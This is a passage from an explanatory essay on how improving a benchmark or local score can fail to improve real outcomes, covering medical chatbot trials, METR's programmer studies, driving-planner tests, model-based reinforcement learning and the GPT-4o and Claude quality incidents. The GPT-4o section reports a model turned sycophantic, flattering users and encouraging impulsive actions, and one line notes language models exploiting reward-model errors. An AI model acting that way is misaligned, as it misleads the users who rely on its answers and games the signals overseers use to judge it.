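Suppose the developer raises the model's accuracy on one group of cases from 55 to 70 per cent, and its confidence rises to match. The benchmark score goes up, but she gains nothing because she still solves all of these cases herself. A further rise from 70 to 80 per cent, however, raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. A developer who knows how she works could give up accuracy on the cases she solves herself and improve it on those where she accepts the model's answer.

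Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise this joint payoff. On an artificial data set made to illustrate the idea, the accuracy of the simpler of their two model types fell from 85.8 to 69.3 per cent, while the average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Choosing the more accurate version would therefore have made the team worse off.

On all four real data sets, however, which covered loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the new training lowered the payoff that the simulated team actually received, with both types of model. For hospital deaths, the simpler model's payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765. Training had mostly raised the *expected* payoff, which gives more credit to a right answer when the model is more confident in it. An exhaustive search for the best simple model, with the data reduced to two features, found gains of at most 0.007 on real data.

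No people took part in the study. It simulated the user with a formula, which assumed that the user always trusted the model's stated confidence and chose rationally. The paper shows that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best partner, but gives little reason to think that developers lose much by choosing it.

### A medical trial with members of the public

That simulated user also gave the model the complete details of every case, whereas a person with a headache has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested how well the public does with a language model's help.

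Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that a patient ought to consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

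The trial had 1,298 adult participants living in the UK. Bean and colleagues assigned 340 to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

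The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a human user. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 33 per cent of the chatbot users named one, about 46 per cent of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which decides what care a patient gets. Both tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

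The transcripts show where the answers went missing.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurs between the scenario and the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards a narrow answer.

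The models also made mistakes. Two gave a right answer at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number to somebody in Britain. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice. In the exchanges, partly reprinted in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told one person to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider painkillers. It told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room.

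The second drop occurs after the model has mentioned a correct condition. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions. Part of this drop is due to the scoring, because one match is enough and a longer list is more likely to contain one.

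The gap between the models' scores and their users' scores is a level gap, and it is very large for conditions. The control group's better result is more worrying, because it suggests that people would have understood their symptoms better without the chatbot. It isn't a reversal in the strict sense, though, since the trial compared different tools rather than more and less accurate versions of the same model. The closest example in the table is Llama 3, which scored 8 points higher than Command R+ on the full scenarios but named a relevant condition less often in conversation. That difference in conversation could easily be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points.

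Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, much more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real users.

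Participants imagined an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than they did. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models will benefit.

### Better questions and better-informed users

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. When a benchmark supplies a tidy case, the model doesn't have to ask. The paper calls the difference between what a patient first says and such a case the "preformulation gap", and proposes scoring models on whether they ask the key questions before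 giving advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) applies the same idea to design and describes Wayfinding AI, an assistant built to draw out the missing context.

Users who already know the subject may need less of this help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial published in 2026, compared 34 students who used a language model on cases of joint and immune disease with 34 who worked without one. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model were right and none of those without it were. Medical students know the vocabulary and can often tell which finding is odd, which could explain why they gained so much when the Oxford participants gained nothing.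 The cases were also harder than those in the Oxford trial. Most people have heard of gallstones and can look them up, so the results from a search engine were harder to improve on there.

Beginners can also gain a lot from using models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices several leading models and plenty of time to work on computer-based biology problems. They outperformed novices without the models on 7 of 8 benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a gap between the two can remain even when the tool helps a great deal.

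Trained professionals can also do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite two examples. In one study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though it generally did better than people alone. For example, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases and a doctor alone is right on 70. If the doctor overrules the model 12 times, correcting 4 errors and changing 8 right answers to wrong ones, together they get 86 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone.

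The results of combining people with AI varied by task and by person. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short on decisions but showed much more promise on creative work. They also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, perhaps because such a person knows better when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-4 came out only three months before the end of that period, so their average result is a poor guide to working with current language models.

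### Experienced programmers with AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial, between February and June 2025, of AI use by 16 programmers on projects they knew very well. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards.

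The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The experimenters then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. When they allowed it, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

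The study covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

The recordings show that the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. They spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and most said they had made major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about them. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any one of these explanations.

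An earlier experiment had found that AI made programmers 56 per cent faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, with automatic tests to show when it worked. Such programs are common in models' training data and don't have to fit into ten years of existing code. Both results could be correct for the settings in which they were measured.

METR has since found signs of a change. In August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect.

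The true speed-up is probably greater, because the developers who expected most from AI kept themselves or their tasks out of the trial. Some wouldn't join if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. If AI halves the time a developer needs for half of his tasks and doesn't affect the others, and he submits only the others, the trial will show no benefit.

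Timing the work also became harder, since developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up, but thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing material acceleration.

Neither trial compared a less accurate model with a more accurate one under the same conditions, so neither can show that improving a model slowed its users down. If anything, the two trials suggest that better tools have brought better results, but they don't show whether developers got the full benefit of the models' improvement or only part of it.

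### What people believe about their own speed

Before the first trial, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 per cent. After months of using it, they estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent, when it had in fact slowed them down. Specialists who hadn't taken part made even less accurate predictions, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

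The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Suppose a developer finishes a task with AI in 60 minutes. If he believes that AI saves 20 per cent of the time, he will think he would have needed 75 minutes without it. The trial's average suggests about 50.

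A firm that judges tools by such estimates will keep a tool that slows its programmers down. With the estimates as the local score, the 2025 result is a reversal, because developers believed the tools made them faster when they were actually slower. Counting lines of code wouldn't have revealed the slowdown, because developers wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI.

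People may value a tool for reasons other than speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. A firm might reasonably accept slightly slower work in exchange for less tired programmers, but it would want to know that it was making that trade.

Self-reported gains from AI have since become much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, as one would expect if some of the extra work is worth less. Looking back to March 2025, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times, although METR's trial was finding a slowdown among its 16 developers that spring. The two groups did different work, so the survey estimates could still be right. METR has some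 doubts about the size of the reported gains, partly because its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and it suspects its staff had the earlier trial in mind.

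## Missing, late and partial feedback

The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI partly because they never found out how long the same task would have taken without it. Developers testing a model can lack similar feedback. In many tests, the model's actions don't affect what it faces next, so the results don't show what its mistakes would lead to.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

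A self-driving car has a planner, a program that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a driving simulator of that name, describes two ways to test a planner. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recording of a human driver's trip and proposes a path at each moment, and the test compares this path with the one the driver took. The recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes, so the planner's outputs do not affect its later inputs.

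In a closed-loop test, the planner's outputs do affect its later inputs. A controller steers a simulated car along the proposed path, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and its planner always steers one degree too far to the left. After a second, the car is 26 centimetres off course. In an open-loop test, the recording then puts the car back in the middle of the lane, where the human driver was, so the error is 26 centimetres every time. In a closed-loop test the error adds up, and a car with 80 centimetres to spare on each side crosses the lane marking after about three seconds. Its cameras then record a view that careful drivers seldom encounter, so the planner has had few examples to learn from.

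Another planner might make the same one-degree error in the middle of the lane but steer back whenever the car drifts, so the car would stay in its lane. The two planners would still get the same open-loop score, because the car never drifts in the recording.

### How errors compound

Many planners learn by imitation, which means that they learn to copy an expert's choices from examples. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how badly an imitator can do once it controls what happens next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake in the situations the expert meets, and let each step of the task have a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

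imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

T appears twice because there are T steps at which the imitator might make its first mistake, and that mistake can then spoil up to T steps.

Suppose the imitator has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step while it is on the expert's path. After its first mistake it never returns to that path, so it gets every later step wrong.

| Steps, T | Expected mistakes if the expert's path resumes after each one | Expected mistakes if the imitator never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit, T²ε |
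|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

When the number of steps doubles, the mistakes in the open-loop column double, while those of the imitator that never recovers almost quadruple. The near-quadrupling can't continue indefinitely, because an imitator can make at most T mistakes in T steps.

The T² limit describes the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the imitator's inability to get back on track after a mistake. If the imitator in the example always recovered within three steps, it would make at most about 1.2 mistakes in 40 steps, instead of 7.2.

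Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method for teaching recovery. The imitator first learns from the expert's own runs. It then performs the task itself while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The imitator learns from all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier approaches. When recovery is possible, its error bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method can't help with mistakes that nobody could recover from, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case it is no better than plain copying. Researchers still use it for driving. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, trains models with DAgger and with recordings of drivers recovering from bad positions.

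### Planners that predict well and drive badly

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested several driving planners in nuPlan, which builds its scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving. Open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked the planners in almost opposite order. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, speed limits and comfort over a 15-second drive. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop results below, the other vehicles react to the car.

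| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |

IDM is a set of rules more than twenty years old for following the vehicle in front at a safe distance. It drove better than all four learned planners but had the worst open-loop score. In one scene it stayed safely on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver, which the open-loop test counted as a large error. A recording contains only one of the acceptable ways to drive, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists as one of the structural reasons why the two kinds of test disagree.

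PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it used only the car's recent movement and the centre line of the planned route, with no information about other vehicles. In one scene, it correctly predicted the human driver's lane in the open-loop test, but in the closed-loop test its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

In two further tests, Dauner and colleagues changed only one of the planner's settings. When they cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

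The other change was to PDM-Hybrid, which takes the path that PDM-Closed proposes and applies a learned correction only to the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it would with PDM-Closed. The correction still doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues applied the correction to the whole path, the open-loop score rose from 84 to 87, but the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

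An earlier version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which ranked 25 teams by the average of one open-loop and two closed-loop scores. The organisers' own entries show how much the open-loop score could matter. IDM beat Urban Driver in both closed-loop tests, by 72 to 68 and 75 to 70, but scored 29 to Urban Driver's 86 in the open-loop test. IDM therefore averaged 59 and Urban Driver 75.

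The closed-loop score still comes from a simulation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which found the same pattern in nuPlan, warns that the simulated traffic also follows IDM, which may favour a planner based on the same rules. This probably explains only part of IDM's lead. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, IDM still beat the best learned planner in Dauner and colleagues' comparison, by 76 to 73. More awkwardly, an exact replay of the human driver's path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. Few people would conclude from this that PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, drives better than a human.

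### Driving benchmarks since 2025

Since then, researchers have built open-loop tests that predict driving performance much better. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes, scores a planned path on whether it would cause a collision, leave the road or make progress, rather than on its distance from the human driver's path. The first version takes one plan and gives the planner no feedback, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop. In the second version, the planner plans again from artificial views that depend on its first plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this kind of two-stage test correlated strongly with closed-loop scores in nuPlan. The average distance from the human path and nuPlan's own open-loop score had almost no correlation with those closed-loop scores.

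*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested on both the first version of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. For the eight planners with complete results, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Distance from the expert's path, available for seven planners, predicted the driving score poorly. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.9.

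Even the better test put some planners in the wrong order. SafeDrive came third of eight on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which Bench2Drive can penalise as "too slow". That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that their version of the scoring reports slow driving separately. In addition, SafeDrive scored higher for progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive (81.8 and 82.3).

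Eight planners is also a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their scores. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the self-driving taxi operator, that found a regular relationship within one family of planners: open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as the developers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between families. An open-loop test may therefore be a good guide for a team enlarging one design but a poor one for a buyer choosing between designs.

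Developers also retrain planners after they go into use, as new recordings arrive. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested such updates on PlanTF, a learned planner. The study updated the same starting version in 12 runs that differed in training method, the order of the new data and random seed. Six of the 12 final versions had a smaller average distance from the human path than the original, but all 12 scored lower than it in closed-loop driving.

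In one of those six runs, the average error fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the error fell further, to 3.03 metres, and the closed-loop score fell to 0.454. The second drop in score could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.182 to +0.036. Li and colleagues scored most versions on only 64 short drives, so the six cases are possible reversals, with much stronger evidence for some than for others.

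The open-loop test did provide some useful information. It ranked the updates to PlanTF in a similar order to the closed-loop test, and it clearly showed the worst failures of a second planner, Diffusion Planner. In one of these failures, the open-loop error rose from 2.98 to 11.17 metres and the closed-loop score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. But relying on the open-loop test would also have meant rejecting a harmless update to Diffusion Planner. That update raised the error to 3.84 metres but left the closed-loop score almost unchanged, at 0.828.

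Closed-loop tests also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the software that runs Bench2Drive and found that its default controller can replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. The model's score may then reflect steering it didn't do. The route points can also differ substantially from those in the model's training data. The original comfort measure suggested that better driving was less comfortable, but with a corrected measure this trade-off disappeared among models that drove at the same speed.

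### Better predictions, worse control

In reinforcement learning, a program, such as one that controls a robot, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns a model of its surroundings that predicts the result of each action, and it uses these predictions to choose what to do. Developers usually train the model to predict the next moment as accurately as possible, hoping that the program will then act well.

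Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between predicting the next step accurately and controlling a system well. In their experiments, better prediction scores did not always come with better control. One reason is that a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong in the situations that matter for control.

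Suppose a delivery robot spends 95 per cent of its time on flat floors and 5 per cent on a narrow ramp, with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. One model's predictions of the robot's position are off by 1 centimetre on the floor and 10 on the ramp, an average error of 1.45 centimetres. Another model's are off by 2 centimetres on the floor and 3 on the ramp, an average of 2.05. The first model has the lower average error, but the robot that uses it falls off the ramp because the error there is larger than the 5-centimetre margin.

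*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) also warns that the program may choose actions that lead to the few situations where an accurate model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through one table leg, a program searching for the shortest route will tend to choose the route through that leg. Language models trained against an imperfect reward model exploit its errors in much the same way. Conversely, a poor model does no harm if the robot never gets into the situations that the model predicts badly.

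Lambert and colleagues suggest weighting some training examples more heavily, so that the model is most accurate where control depends on it. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy, the rule for choosing actions, on a single shared objective. Any update to either that raises this objective also raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reviewed many such remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still described the best way to train the model as unresolved.

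A weak correlation between prediction and control means that some models with better prediction scores controlled the robot worse than models with lower ones. Measuring how often improving a given model makes a robot act worse would take before-and-after tests like those on IDM and PDM-Hybrid.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can also arrive within seconds but cover only part of the outcome. A ChatGPT user can click "thumbs up" right after reading a reply. If the reply praised a bad business plan, she may follow it and lose her savings a year later, but her rating will not reflect that loss.

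OpenAI relied on signals of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update because it made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model pursuing people's approval, for instance through flattery, without improving its answers. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

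In training, OpenAI rewarded the model's replies using a mix of signals, such as whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its training data was.

According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. Training would then favour flattery even though both signals are as accurate as before.

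Before the release, OpenAI checked the new version in several ways:

1. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good.
2. It ran safety evaluations, which concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
3. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
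4. It ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable figures than to a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

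The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

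This was a reversal, because the measures OpenAI used to choose the new version favoured it while the replies got worse by the company's own standards. The evidence comes from OpenAI's description, though, which gives no figures for how strongly users in the A/B test preferred the new version, how much more often the model flattered people, or how many people acted on bad advice.

The cause of the sycophancy is uncertain. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that the thumbs signal was responsible. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To find out what the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have had to train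 the same update with and without it, but neither account reports such a test.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against a model was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

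The last of these is the hardest to put into practice. A long-term measure covers more of what matters, but a team that waits three months to learn whether users are satisfied can't use the result to choose between two versions this week.

### When evaluations don't register the harm

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problems with Claude models in the summer of 2025 to three faults in the systems that deliver the models' answers to users. In this case, nobody was trying to raise a score.

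The first fault appeared on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's next message to the same server as the last.

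Language models write by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then picking one. The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words or characters probable, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. The third came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable word, and had added a workaround. In late August its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in the same calculation, which the workaround had been hiding.

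In early August, users began complaining of a decline that Anthropic's evaluations didn't show. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

By a rough calculation, the first fault would have had little effect on a benchmark score. If 0.8 per cent of the requests in a 500-task test go to the wrong server, the fault affects about 4 tasks. If the model fails 2 of these because of it, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that normally passes 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. A test that uses different servers from the public would not show the fault at all. But a user whose messages keep going to the wrong server may get repeated bad answers.

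The benchmark served as the comparator here, and it failed to detect the harm. Anthropic reports no local score that rose as the answers got worse, so the case is not a reversal. It belongs with suboptimisation only because the benchmark would also miss this harm if someone were pursuing a score.

### Three more changes in 2026

In the spring of 2026 users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three separate changes. Unlike the faults of 2025, all three were meant to improve something, and two of them did what Anthropic had intended.

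On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Most users kept the new default, although they could have changed it. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the old default. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality had dropped, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

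On 26 March Anthropic made a change to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user resumed a conversation after more than an hour, so that resuming would be cheaper and faster. Because of a programming error, the system deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started the task, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had not caught the error in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, or use by its own staff. The error occurred only in conversations that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

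The third change is the closest to suboptimisation. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a drop of 3 per cent, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

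In this small reversal, shorter answers came with worse coding. Anthropic compared the same models with and without the instruction, so the evidence about the cause is better than in the GPT-4o case. The evidence about the size of the effect is weak, because it comes from one evaluation out of an unstated number and doesn't show how much worse the code was for users.

In both years the delay made the faults harder to separate. These are the times from each change to the first fix or withdrawal:

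| Change | Introduced | First fix or withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Unlikely characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of Claude's reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
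| Limits on the length of Claude's answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

A change that lasts a month overlaps with everything else the company changes that month. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, all three of that summer's faults were active, affecting different models and users. Anthropic had also changed how it spread work across its servers that day, but its engineers didn't immediately connect this change to the complaints, because it was routine and the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

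## Faster output ahead of a bottleneck

Feedback also comes late when people have more work than they can check. Software usually passes through several stages. A programmer writes a change, a reviewer checks it, and somebody releases the finished version to users. The throughput of a stage is the number of units of work that pass through it in a given time. The bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits the throughput of the whole process.

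Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, popularised the idea in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a struggling factory. Its hero takes a troop of scouts on a hike and sees that the troop as a whole can't go faster than its slowest boy. If the boys in front speed up, they only stretch the line. The troop speeds up after the others take some of the weight from the slow boy's rucksack. In the factory, the stretched line corresponds to piles of half-finished parts in front of the slowest machine.

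Speeding up a stage before the bottleneck can improve that stage's figures without delivering more to the customer. AI tools speed up the writing of code, but whether customers get more as a result depends largely on how much spare capacity the reviewers have.

### How long a change waits

Say a firm's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and its programmers submit 8. Some changes will still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. When three arrive at once, two of them wait, and the reviewers can't recover the time they spent idle when none were arriving.

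In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. The reviewers take them one at a time, in order, and can complete an average of μ a day. Review times also vary at random, in such a way that a review already under way always has the same expected time left. The average time W from submission to the end of review then follows in three steps:

1. A new change finds an average of L others ahead of it, including any under review. Each needs 1/μ of a day on average, and so does the new change, so W = (L + 1)/μ.
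2. If λ changes arrive each day and each stays for W days, the average number present is L = λW.
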